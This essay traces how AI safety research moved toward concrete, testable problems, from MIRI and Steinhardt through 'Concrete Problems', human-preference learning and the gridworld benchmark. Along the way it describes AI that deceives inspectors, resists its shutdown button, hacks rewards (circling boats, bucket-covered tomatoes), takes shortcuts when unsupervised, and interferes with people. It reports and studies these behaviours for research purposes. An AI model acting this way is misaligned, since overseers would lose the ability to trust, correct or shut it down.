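Muehlhauser's encounters support the claim that researchers ignore arguments about the far future, but he soon heard signs of interest. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reports that, after outreach by several institutes and Stuart Russell's discussions at conferences, AI researchers were beginning to say that the subject looked important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. This is hearsay, and MIRI had an interest in believing it because it hoped to raise $1.7 million that year, largely to develop a technical agenda. Still, the report fits Steinhardt's advice that researchers need a well-identified next difficulty.

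If the report was accurate, the first premise is too strong. Some researchers would listen to the long-term argument, at least from the co-author of a leading textbook, but could not act on it until someone gave them a problem to work on. That is a good reason to offer concrete problems, but not to leave the long-term purpose out of the description.

Many others did stay away. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter, which resembles Steinhardt's complaint about evangelising. The article links the later growth of interest to transformative AI having become a more mainstream idea. On that account, researchers became interested partly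 because their expectations about AI changed, and redescribing the problem could not have changed those expectations by itself.

In 2014 there was less evidence that machine learning researchers would see engineering failures as their own problem. Steinhardt spoke mostly about program analysts. The engineers Muehlhauser quoted in his post on transparency distrusted neural networks, but they worked on safety-related applications, so their distrust is little evidence of what the people who built the networks thought. "Concrete Problems" was a bet that the builders would be interested too. In his post for Google, Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research. He also described the five problems as long-term research questions, so presenting them as concrete did not hide the long horizon.

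### Does enough of the problem survive?

The most serious doubts concern the third premise. The critics of "trustworthy programs" whom Muehlhauser mentioned feared that the work would be barely valuable, and one reason for that fear is that many others were already working in the area. Muehlhauser himself said that program analysis and program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs from specifications) already received far more investment than MIRI's kind of research. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* omits program verification mainly because "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic". This is a drawback of choosing legible problems, because a field has often already started on the problems it readily recognises. Steinhardt's favourite problem, formal specification, was a partial exception, since researchers recognised it but hardly anyone was working on it.

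A description can also leave out the hard part of a problem. In a post on safety engineering that August, MIRI (2014) began much as Steinhardt had recommended, with the difficulty of testing autonomous machines such as Mars rovers. The post then argued that general AI would bring different kinds of danger. For example, a program might work out that passing human safety inspections would better serve its goals, and so choose actions that make it look safer than it is. A researcher who thinks only in terms of conventional software faults would have little reason to look for this behavior.

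At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky asked for an agent that chooses its actions by their consequences but has no incentive to get rid of its shutdown button. Steinhardt restated this as a question about programs, in which a machine checks an input every thousand instructions or so and halts if it reads a one. He was certain that program verification researchers had solved minor variations of it. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it. An agent that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks will put its hand in front of the button, because being switched off means a shorter stack. Steinhardt agreed that an agent built to his description would do this. He then separated an easy version of the problem from a hard one, which he thought depended on several other unsolved problems.

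Translating the question into the terms of an established field had removed what made it difficult. Steinhardt recovered the difficult part because Yudkowsky was there to object, but someone who reads a redescribed problem in a paper has no one to point out what was lost.

Muehlhauser's own evidence was that he had seen puzzle-solvers drift at MIRI's workshops. He attributed this to the problems they chose, since people aiming to publish in a mathematics journal picked different pieces to work on than people trying to make AI safe. By far the most new progress came from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

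This is real experience, but it transfers poorly to machine learning. According to MIRI, 35 researchers attended its five workshops in 2013. Of the 15 with doctorates, nine had them in mathematics and four in computer science, and the workshop topics were mostly logic and decision theory. A researcher can't tell from a proof's validity whether it is still relevant to AI. An engineer whose robot still breaks vases at least knows that the robot is not yet safe, although she too could perfect a solution that works only for vases.

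MIRI found that newcomers struggled to contribute at workshops and needed better tutorials and more time. The people who cared most about safe AI had often followed the research longest, so their results may have come as much from experience as from motive. Muehlhauser's review mostly relied on Yudkowsky's view of what counted as Friendly AI research (MIRI's term for work on safe advanced AI). Steinhardt did not expect decision theory to be relevant, so he had less reason to mind if people moved away from it.

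Steinhardt answered the drift objection by saying that drift would be less of a problem for program synthesis than for decision theory, because more people could see how program synthesis bears on AI safety. Researchers who can see the purpose in the problem itself don't need a separate conviction to keep them working toward it. This is a good answer as long as the apparent relevance is real. Steinhardt also warned that work on easier problems might prove entirely different in character from the work that harder ones require.

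Muehlhauser gave the best example in favour of the redescription. Engineers had formally verified seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, and run ordinary unverified software on top of it. He imagined an AI built the same way a couple of decades later, with a fully verified decision-making core, perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, and whatever methods worked for vision and movement. People who had never thought about superintelligence could build most of the tools for this. He pointed out that their work would not settle what values the AI should have, but he thought it would solve a large part of the problem.

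He doubted that the same framing would bring people to the work that Yudkowsky considered useful. He himself thought a wider range of approaches might help, so he could use the framing honestly and expect some benefit from the resulting work. Someone who thinks that many kinds of engineering progress would help therefore loses little by describing the problem this way, while someone who thinks that everything depends on a few strange properties of self-improving agents would expect the description to leave out nearly all of the problem.

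A division of labour could reduce the loss. Muehlhauser's review argued that much of the research could be done "by a broad community" without the Friendly AI label, but that years of specialisation help in finding and formulating the problems. "Concrete Problems" fits this pattern fairly well. Several of its authors had thought about advanced AI for years, and they chose five problems that a reader could work on without sharing their opinions. Having specialists pose the problems guards against drift at that stage, but not later, when others decide which version to solve.

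### Persuasion and belief

Steinhardt's reason for recommending the framing was strategic. He was advising an organisation on how to win collaborators, and he offered the framing as a way to persuade them.

But he did not hold the views about self-improving AI that the framing left out, so in recommending it he wasn't hiding his own opinions. When he said that the safety of autonomous systems mattered even without those views, he was describing his own position. The same text would have been less candid coming from Yudkowsky, because it would have omitted his main reasons for concern.

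His preference for near-term problems did not depend on persuading others in the same way. He told Muehlhauser that his own actions depended little on when AI would arrive, because he could already point to the next fundamental issues. That would be a reason to work on them even if he could persuade nobody else to. He might well have recommended the framing even if he had accepted MIRI's whole view, since he thought people could be made to care without controversial claims.

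Steinhardt did not disagree with MIRI about everything, though. He asked Muehlhauser whether it was really hard to convince people that human-level AI would change everything, which suggests he found the claim fairly obvious. The Future of Life Institute's later profile of him, *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, quotes him as writing that AI might automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades. An appeal to software errors leaves out stakes of that size, even if it omits no belief he held about self-improving agents.

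In 2013 Amodei, by contrast, wanted to tell academics why they should care, and he expected them to respond. That is closer to arguing for the original problem than to redescribing it. The transcripts are therefore much better evidence that legibility influenced Steinhardt than that it influenced Amodei, who was first author on "Concrete Problems".

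## Publishability and the growth of a field

Researchers can recognise a problem as theirs and still see no way to publish work on it. Publishability is the degree to which work on a problem yields results that reviewers can judge and accept. Formal specification, Steinhardt's first choice in January 2014, was legible to program analysts but not very publishable. Reviewers would have had no agreed way to tell whether a new formal definition of "careful behaviour" was better than the previous one. In the conversation that MIRI published, Steinhardt said he thought others would be especially interested if MIRI could come up with a good metric for progress, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

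Amodei made a similar point in August 2016 when explaining why AI researchers had liked "Concrete Problems". In the interview that Conn transcribed, he said that sceptics of long-term risk, such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, had mostly objected to the idea's vagueness because they could not see how anyone would work on it. "Concrete Problems" posed the problem so that a researcher could "actually sit down and write a paper on it".

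Amodei gave this explanation of other people's enthusiasm two months after the paper came out, and it does not show that he chose the problems because they were publishable. He said his main goal was to get some good technical research done, and that he would see afterwards whether the field needed more people. He promised follow-up papers on real systems and hoped that interesting results in one place would draw more people in, which he called the usual dynamic.

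### Experiments attached to the problems

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and in "Concrete Problems" they proposed experiments for each one. The paper itself does not give publishability as a reason for choosing them.

Amodei and colleagues suggested studying side effects in a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many obstacles, such as vases. The agent isn't told to avoid the vases, but it receives a general penalty for disturbing its surroundings, and the researcher checks whether it learns to leave the vases alone. The obstacles change at random in every episode while the goal stays the same, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route. If this works, the researcher moves on to real environments and finally to new tasks.

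For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes starting with standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes, and the researcher measures whether it learns nearly as quickly as an agent that sees the reward every time. The paper predicts that this will succeed because the reward in such tasks is so simple. The next step is Atari games, where the agent might ask for the reward at a few informative moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up. After that, a person could provide the rewards directly for a harder task such as robot locomotion.

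Both experiments produce numbers that a reviewer can check, which are the count of vases broken on unfamiliar courses and the learning speed compared with full reward. They also fit the usual form of a machine learning paper, in which the researcher takes an environment, measures how well existing methods perform and tries to beat them.

### Karnofsky's argument for building a field

Karnofsky put more weight on the people the work would attract. In the case for funding that Open Philanthropy published in May 2016, he wrote that solutions to present technical problems might reduce accident risks directly or lead to techniques that would. Work on these problems might also build up the community of people who would eventually deal with the risks of more advanced systems, and he thought it would be difficult to build that community "in the absence of concrete technical challenges".

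He argued that helping the field to grow could be useful even if the specific work that Open Philanthropy funded was not. This matters a great deal if advanced AI is decades away, because techniques from 2016 might be obsolete by then, but people who had spent years on the subject could work on whatever problems had arisen.

The need for publishable work explains why a funder could not simply pay people to think about the long term. Karnofsky judged that AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with potential risks. A grant can cover a student's salary for three years, but she will then need a job, and hiring committees look at publications. If her research on long-term risks yields none, she has to choose between continuing it and advancing her career.

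The argument is weakest in assuming that the recruits will stay and will turn to the harder problems when the time comes. Someone who has written three papers about avoiding vases may become an expert on accidents in advanced AI, or she may leave for the next popular benchmark. The recruits will also become the field's reviewers, and if they all joined to run tidy experiments, they may be poor judges of other kinds of work. Karnofsky partly anticipated this, since he thought Open Philanthropy would build the field best if the people it supported were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

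The early numbers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that concrete problems in particular led to publications. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute had awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, which had already published "scores of scientific papers". Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000 to that programme. But the institute was describing its own success, and it had chosen the teams in 2015, a year before "Concrete Problems" was published. One of the winners listed in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* was a MIRI project on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with those of humans. Money and a respectable call for proposals could evidently produce papers without the five problems set out in "Concrete Problems". The number of papers also doesn't show how many of the researchers stayed in the field.

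### Learning from human preferences

Christiano and Amodei took up the scalable oversight proposal themselves. With four co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, they trained agents that never saw the score of the task they were learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a procedure with three parts that run at the same time:

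1. The agent acts, and training makes it better at earning a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns from these choices which behaviour deserves a high reward.

The predictor works much like a chess rating system. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards it predicts for two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one clip is ahead by 2, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the predictor to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

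On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them and beat a standard method on the driving game Enduro, but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human oversight was no longer far more expensive than computing.

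The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip, so this task is closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. The result is also harder to judge, because they could only show a video of it. Atari games have a true score, which they could plot even though they hid it from the agent. Most of the paper's evidence therefore comes from tasks where human feedback was not really needed.

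One of their tests produced reward hacking. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so volleys repeated endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of failure, and other researchers could use this practical finding and try to improve on it.

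Amodei kept his promise of a follow-up within a year with "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017). The paper is weaker evidence that concrete problems attracted new people, because two of its six authors had co-written "Concrete Problems" and a third, Jan Leike of DeepMind, had already published with MIRI researchers in 2016.

### A benchmark for safety

Amodei and colleagues had also suggested a benchmark for safe exploration, a shared test for comparing methods. It would be a suite of toy environments with traps that a careless agent would fall into but a clever one could predict. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a suite covering eight problems, including side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift. They pointed out that shared datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, had sped up other parts of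 machine learning, and that AI safety had no comprehensive set of environments.

A gridworld is a small board, here at most ten cells by ten, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike and colleagues gave each one a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In the side effects environment, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for every step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for two routes. An agent that pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, gets a reward of 45, but the performance function deducts 10, leaving 35. A slightly longer route, which pushes the box sideways, scores 43 on both. The unsafe route therefore scores two points higher on reward but eight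 points lower on performance.

Leike and colleagues trained two recent agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In four environments, both agents earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden measure. In the side effects environment, they moved the box without regard to whether they could move it back. On a boat-racing track, they went back and forth instead of completing laps. In a garden where the reward depended on how many tomatoes looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered. They also took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

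The researchers expected these failures, since neither agent had any mechanism for pursuing a goal it could not observe. In most fields it would be hard to publish a finding that a tool fails at something nobody designed it to do, but on a new benchmark such a failure is useful because it gives later researchers a score to improve on.

The format could also include ideas from the older discussion. Leike and colleagues chose their challenges with very powerful agents in mind, and they developed the absent supervisor environment with Max Harms and others at MIRI. They compared it with what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only while it has to. Many researchers found this worry speculative, but the environment turned it into a small puzzle that a student could run on a laptop.

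Researchers still use the gridworld suite. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the gridworlds to language models as text, listing the available actions but not describing the objective, the reward or the safety problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses five of the gridworlds and adds five scenarios that place the same hazards in ordinary software work, such as migrating a database. Two papers are too few to measure the suite's influence, but they show that a well-specified problem can outlast the systems it was first tested on, such as A2C.

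### What reviewers made of MIRI's theory

Open Philanthropy had much more trouble judging MIRI's research, most of which had no benchmark and no obvious place in an academic subfield. Before deciding on a grant in 2016, it examined five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assessed the quality of the work. Four technical advisors also assessed its relevance to AI risk. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a whole day.

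The reviewers concluded that MIRI's work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and that its total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. This was still MIRI's largest grant to date (MIRI, 2016).

The individual reviews were more mixed than the overall verdict. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer called a paper on theorem provers that reason about their own proofs "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

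The other two papers, on reasoning about mathematics with limited computing time, did worse. The first was about how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements, such as a probability of about 1/10 that some extremely remote digit of π is 7. One reviewer saw no reason to focus on the particular properties MIRI had chosen and noted that the algorithm was impossibly slow. Another was not very impressed either, but called the significance of the result "to a large extent a subjective question". The second paper was about predictions whose outcomes arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, while another thought a postdoc or junior professor could do so in a couple of weeks.

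This comparison has weaknesses. The four advisors who judged the relevance of MIRI's agenda, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, all co-wrote "Concrete Problems", which set out a rival agenda. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The outside reviewers had no such stake, but the selection of papers may have hurt MIRI. In a forum thread titled *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a MIRI representative said that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI sent for the review that was written with academic publication in mind. That paper, which Leike co-wrote, appeared at a conference in 2016, so at least some theoretical work on AI safety was publishable. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy's verdict was more negative than MIRI suggested, because the funder also doubted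 that the research would do much about AI risk.

MIRI had expected a lukewarm response. Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, released the predictions he had made beforehand in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. For outside reviews of the paper on unproved statements, he gave a 60% chance of "meh" and 20% each of "good" and "bad". MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the reviews are poor evidence about MIRI's progress, but the research also had low publishability, because even substantial progress was unlikely to impress reviewers.

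Open Philanthropy later renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, despite the low publishability of MIRI's work, and recalled how difficult it had been to evaluate the technical quality of the research. Few researchers can count on a funder that will commission twelve reviewers and assign someone to read for 100 hours, so most need to do work whose point a conference's ordinary reviewers can see.

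### Measurable work and important work

The danger is that researchers will choose problems because they are easy to measure rather than because they are important. In a small example, *AI Safety Gridworlds* left out interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), formal verification, scalable oversight and several other problems because they were harder to turn into gridworlds, though Leike and colleagues did not consider them unimportant. Such omissions do little harm in one paper that states them openly, and some of the same researchers studied human oversight elsewhere that year. It would do more harm if a generation of students assumed that the field's only problems were the ones that already had benchmarks.

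Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection in an email before the reviews. He thought progress in AI safety at that stage mostly meant gaining conceptual clarity, and that the techniques people would eventually use would have very simple cores. Such an idea might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw difficult proofs, which impress reviewers, as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, reviewers penalise the most useful results for looking easy. Soares added that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that were "an awkward fit for academia", because academics were likely to neglect them.

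This defence would excuse bad work just as well. Reviewers may fail to see the point of a paper whether the researcher is confused or ahead of the field, and without outside criticism she can't easily tell which she is. At MIRI, for example, Soares had predicted that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result on delayed predictions incorrect. An outside reviewer then found several gaps in the proof that its authors had missed and concluded that its validity "cannot be established", though the reviewer suspected that it could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications that filled in the disputed steps, so the theorem survived.

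That is a good argument for review, but a weaker one for choosing problems by their publishability. The papers were already public as preprints, and Open Philanthropy paid for the criticism. Review is also much better at checking the quality of research than whether it will make AI safer. Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, wanted the outside academics to judge the argument, novelty, difficulty and significance of the results, but not whether they would reduce AI risk. Similarly, reviewers of a paper on the vase experiment could confirm that the agent broke fewer vases, but not that the same method would make a far more capable system safer. Publishable problems attract regular, inexpensive criticism of whether a result is true and new, but researchers still have to decide for themselves whether it is important.

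Yudkowsky did not object to problems that outsiders could take up. In the same email he wrote that much of the benefit came from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open", and he expected simple ideas to win over future graduate students. "Concrete Problems" tried to do something similar. He disagreed with the paper about which problems were worth posing, and he had much less faith in reviewers to recognise a good answer.

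## Tractability and experiments on existing systems

Of the reasons for studying existing systems, tractability depends least on an audience. A problem is more tractable the more progress people can expect from working on it now. Existing systems are the only ones available for experiments, so a researcher who believes she learns mainly from experiments has a reason to study them even if nobody reads her results.

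### The feedback loop

Amodei gave this reason in August 2016, in the interview that Conn transcribed, when he told Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, how he differed from people who worried about long-term risk. He thought scenarios like Bostrom's might eventually arise, and he was glad that someone was thinking about them. His difference was "more tactical" and came from the importance he placed on "the empirical feedback loop". A researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, perhaps finds only part of the problem, and tries again. Amodei said that science in general had gained a lot from working this way.

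Feedback from experiments could matter so much because mistakes accumulate over a long argument. Suppose an argument about advanced AI has ten steps, and the person making it gets each step right 80% of the time. Without correction, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If she can test each step before she relies on it, she can remove many of the mistakes. The benefit is smaller for people who rarely make mistakes or whose arguments are short. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussion of extreme scenarios could lack precision, and mistakes in an imprecise argument are hard to notice.

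Amodei's interest in safety began with failures he could measure. He had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers did very well on similar recordings but terribly on accented or noisy speech. "Concrete Problems" reports that some of its authors had also seen such systems remain highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

The paper proposed training a leading speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. The aim was calibration, which means that the system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a recogniser gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 words, about 900 of them should be correct. If only 600 are correct when the speaker has an accent, the system is badly overconfident. The researcher can then change something and measure again, but must also check that the system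 has not become worse on the original data. This approach had started to produce results before the paper came out, as one of its authors had found that training on several kinds of speech helped with new kinds.

### Steinhardt's version, 2014 and 2015

Steinhardt had reached a similar position by thinking about the order in which to take problems. In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI published, he said that researchers could work on the next fundamental issues whether advanced AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away. He said that his work might change if it was only ten years away, but he thought that very unlikely. This exception matters because working up through a series of easier problems takes time.

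He also thought the field was ready, because researchers already had tools for safety work that might scale up to more complex systems. This claim is more specific than Amodei's, since a feedback loop is useful only to someone who has an idea to test.

Muehlhauser doubted that engineers would always be able to test a system, adjust it and test it again. They can do this with a self-driving car, which they can turn off between tests, but he thought a strongly self-improving AI would be too capable for that. Steinhardt still found it more promising to approach the harder problem by working on the easier ones.

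A year later Steinhardt partly conceded Muehlhauser's point. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* asks whether AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and whether it also needs extra precautions. Steinhardt answered the first question with a definite yes. He described machine learning models as opaque, fragile and hard to divide into separate parts, and said researchers had few practical ways to tell when a model trained in one situation would work in another. He expected his colleagues to agree, but thought they were doing very little about these problems compared with their work on making systems more capable.

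He tentatively favored extra precautions, and two of his reasons bear directly on experiments. The first was that an AI which learns from experience and runs much faster than a person might change too quickly for the usual trial and error. The second was that wrong values are harder for an AI to detect than false facts. An AI that has learned a false fact will make wrong predictions, which it can notice and correct, but learning the wrong values need not produce any error it can see. Its training will correct those values only if someone notices the problem and supplies the correction.

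These reasons limit Amodei's argument but do not defeat it. People can still use trial and error on weak systems even if it will be impossible on strong ones, and doing so may reduce the number of things they have to get right the first time. How much of what they learn will carry over to stronger systems is a separate question. The point about values does mean that trial and error needs a person who can recognise a bad result, which is easy when the result is a broken vase.

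Steinhardt named five areas where he thought researchers could make important progress at once:

- learning values from people instead of writing them in by hand
- learning from indirect or unreliable evidence, since people often act against their own values
- specifying desirable behaviour formally and verifying it
- making an AI's reasoning transparent
- studying particular risks, such as the use of machine learning in cyber-attacks

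He called the objection that this work was too early "quite reasonable in the abstract", but replied that people already understood some of the risks well enough to work on them, and that much of the work would also make existing systems more usable. That work would still be useful if advanced AI turned out to be distant or to look nothing like the systems of 2015. Amodei and colleagues made the same argument when they called their empirical focus "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks.

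### A box, a vase and a cup

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems" makes a general worry testable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. In an illustration with invented numbers, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each move. The short path breaks the vase, takes 4 moves and scores 10 − 4 = 6. The detour takes 6 moves and scores 10 − 6 = 4, so a robot that maximises its score breaks the vase.

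The designer now subtracts 5 points for each object, other than the box, that ends up different from how it started. The short path's score drops to 1 and the detour's stays at 4, so the vase stays intact. The designer didn't have to mention vases, so the same penalty protects the lamp and the laptop.

The penalty causes a problem when a person clearing a table is also going to move a cup. The moved cup counts as a changed object, so the detour now scores 4 − 5 = −1. If the robot spends 3 extra moves stopping the person, only the box changes and the robot scores 10 − 9 = 1. The penalty that protected the vase therefore also gives the robot an incentive to interfere with the person.

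The remedy is to compare the final state of the room with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The cup would have moved anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for it and the detour scores 4 again. Stopping the person now counts as a change the robot caused, which adds a 5-point penalty to the 3 moves.

| What the robot does | No charge | Charge for changes from the start | Charge for changes from doing nothing |
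|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short path, breaks the vase, ignores the cup | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Takes the detour, ignores the cup | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Takes the detour, stops the person | 1 | 1 | −4 |

A smaller charge would also have worked here, but only by luck. The detour takes 2 extra moves, so any charge above 2 protects the vase. Stopping the person takes 3 moves, so any charge below 3 leaves the person alone. A charge of 2.5 does both. If the detour took 4 extra moves, no charge would work, because it would have to be above 4 for the vase and below 3 for the person. When the robot's effects are compared with doing nothing, the designer only has to set the charge above the number of extra moves in the detour. If she sets it too high, though, the robot will refuse any delivery that involves shifting a chair.

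The original worry was that a machine with a narrow goal would ruin whatever the goal leaves out. A researcher can do little to test that in a laboratory, but she can check whether a trained agent goes around vases in rooms it has never encountered, and whether it lets people move their cups. When OpenAI announced the paper, Christiano and Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today". They answered by restating each of the five problems as a question that researchers could test, such as whether an agent can learn to navigate without ever falling off a ledge.

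But Amodei and colleagues found the problem with the cup by reasoning rather than experiment. They saw that a penalty on all change would make an agent resist other people's actions. They found the faults in a proposal to penalise empowerment the same way. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can affect its future state. Penalising it might discourage a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Yet an agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the power to a million homes. The penalty could also lead a robot to destroy a vase so that it no longer had the option of breaking it.

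Being specific therefore provided some of the benefits that Amodei credited to experiments. A theorist with a well-posed problem can also find this sort of mistake without a robot. Experiments are needed for questions that the arithmetic cannot settle. In the example, the designer has a list of objects and knows what would have happened if the robot had stood still. A real system has to learn both from camera images, and only a trial will show whether the penalty still works when the system gets them slightly wrong.

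### What "concrete" meant

"Concrete Problems" described five problems, but the evidence in 2016 that they had already caused trouble was very uneven. It was strongest for distributional shift, where the authors had their own experience with speech systems and Amodei could point to a public embarrassment at Google.

In May 2015, Google launched Photos, an app that labelled people's pictures automatically. Jacky Alcine, a software developer in New York, found that it had labelled him and a friend, both black, as gorillas. Google said it was appalled, and its executive Yonatan Zunger called the error one of the bugs "you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015).

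In the interview, Amodei blamed the training data, which he said included pictures of white people and of monkeys but none of people with a different skin colour. He said the system should have detected that the picture was unfamiliar and been cautious about labelling it. Zunger had mentioned other possible causes at the time. NDTV reported him as saying that obscured faces can cause problems in image recognition, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. His remark was about image recognition generally and is compatible with Amodei's account, but it makes the case a less certain example of distributional shift than Amodei suggested.

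The objective function may also have been at fault. If training counts only the fraction of images that a system labels correctly, it penalizes calling a person a gorilla as much as calling a spaniel a terrier. Amodei made a similar point when he said that the network did not know the label was offensive.

The case also shows that a visible failure doesn't guarantee a solution. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes a Google spokesperson confirming that the company removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the incident, and that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported that the label was still missing eight years later. A company can respond to clear feedback by hiding the error without fixing its cause. Researchers who want to know why the system was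 wrong, and whether it will be wrong about something else, have to keep investigating after the complaints stop.

Safe exploration was also a familiar problem in 2016, at least to people who trained robots. They mostly managed it with simulators and fixed safety rules, so disasters that those methods could not prevent were still hypothetical.

The evidence for reward hacking was mixed. Agents had exploited glitches to win video games, and advertising systems that showed popular adverts in larger type could make a brief burst of popularity permanent. But Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that in "today's relatively simple systems" such problems might not occur, or that developers could correct them without much harm, as when a broken advertising system loses some revenue until someone fixes it. Most earlier research was theoretical, and the authors wanted experiments that deliberately caused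 reward hacking. One suggestion was a more realistic "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning a high reward.

The examples of side effects and scalable oversight were mostly hypothetical. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated both with an imaginary cleaning robot, which Amodei told Baum was meant as "kind of a parable". He was fairly optimistic about cleaning robots themselves but worried about how subtle human preferences can be. For example, a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. The paper explained the lack of real cases by saying that side effects are much more likely in complex environments and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given even if the problems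 were never going to appear.

A problem thus counted as "concrete" if a researcher could describe an experiment for it, even if the failure had not yet happened, and tractability requires no more than that. However, the title made the less familiar problems seem somewhat more credible by associating them with failures that people had already seen.

In December 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark published OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which describes reward hacking by an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20%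 more than human players.

OpenAI's researchers put the boat-racing game into an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. They did not intend the game to produce a failure. This makes the failure better evidence than a delusion box would have been, because an experiment designed to produce a failure can't show how often it occurs by accident. A single accidental case can't show that either, and this one did no harm.

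The example also led to more exact ideas about what had gone wrong. DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal. Some shaping rewards are safe. For example, if the agent gains points for getting closer to the finish and loses the same number for moving away, it gains nothing overall from a lap of the lagoon. Hitting the targets earned points on every lap, and the agent never lost any, so circling became the best strategy.

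*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proved a general theorem about the kind of failure seen in the boat race. It defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change in behaviour raises the score on one while lowering it on the other. If an agent may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one function is constant and so rewards all behaviour equally. Other unhackable pairs exist when the agent has a limited set of behaviours to choose from. Experiments could not have proved this, but the boat gave the theorists a clear case to start from, which is a good example of what Amodei hoped experiments would do for the subject.

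### Failures outside the laboratory

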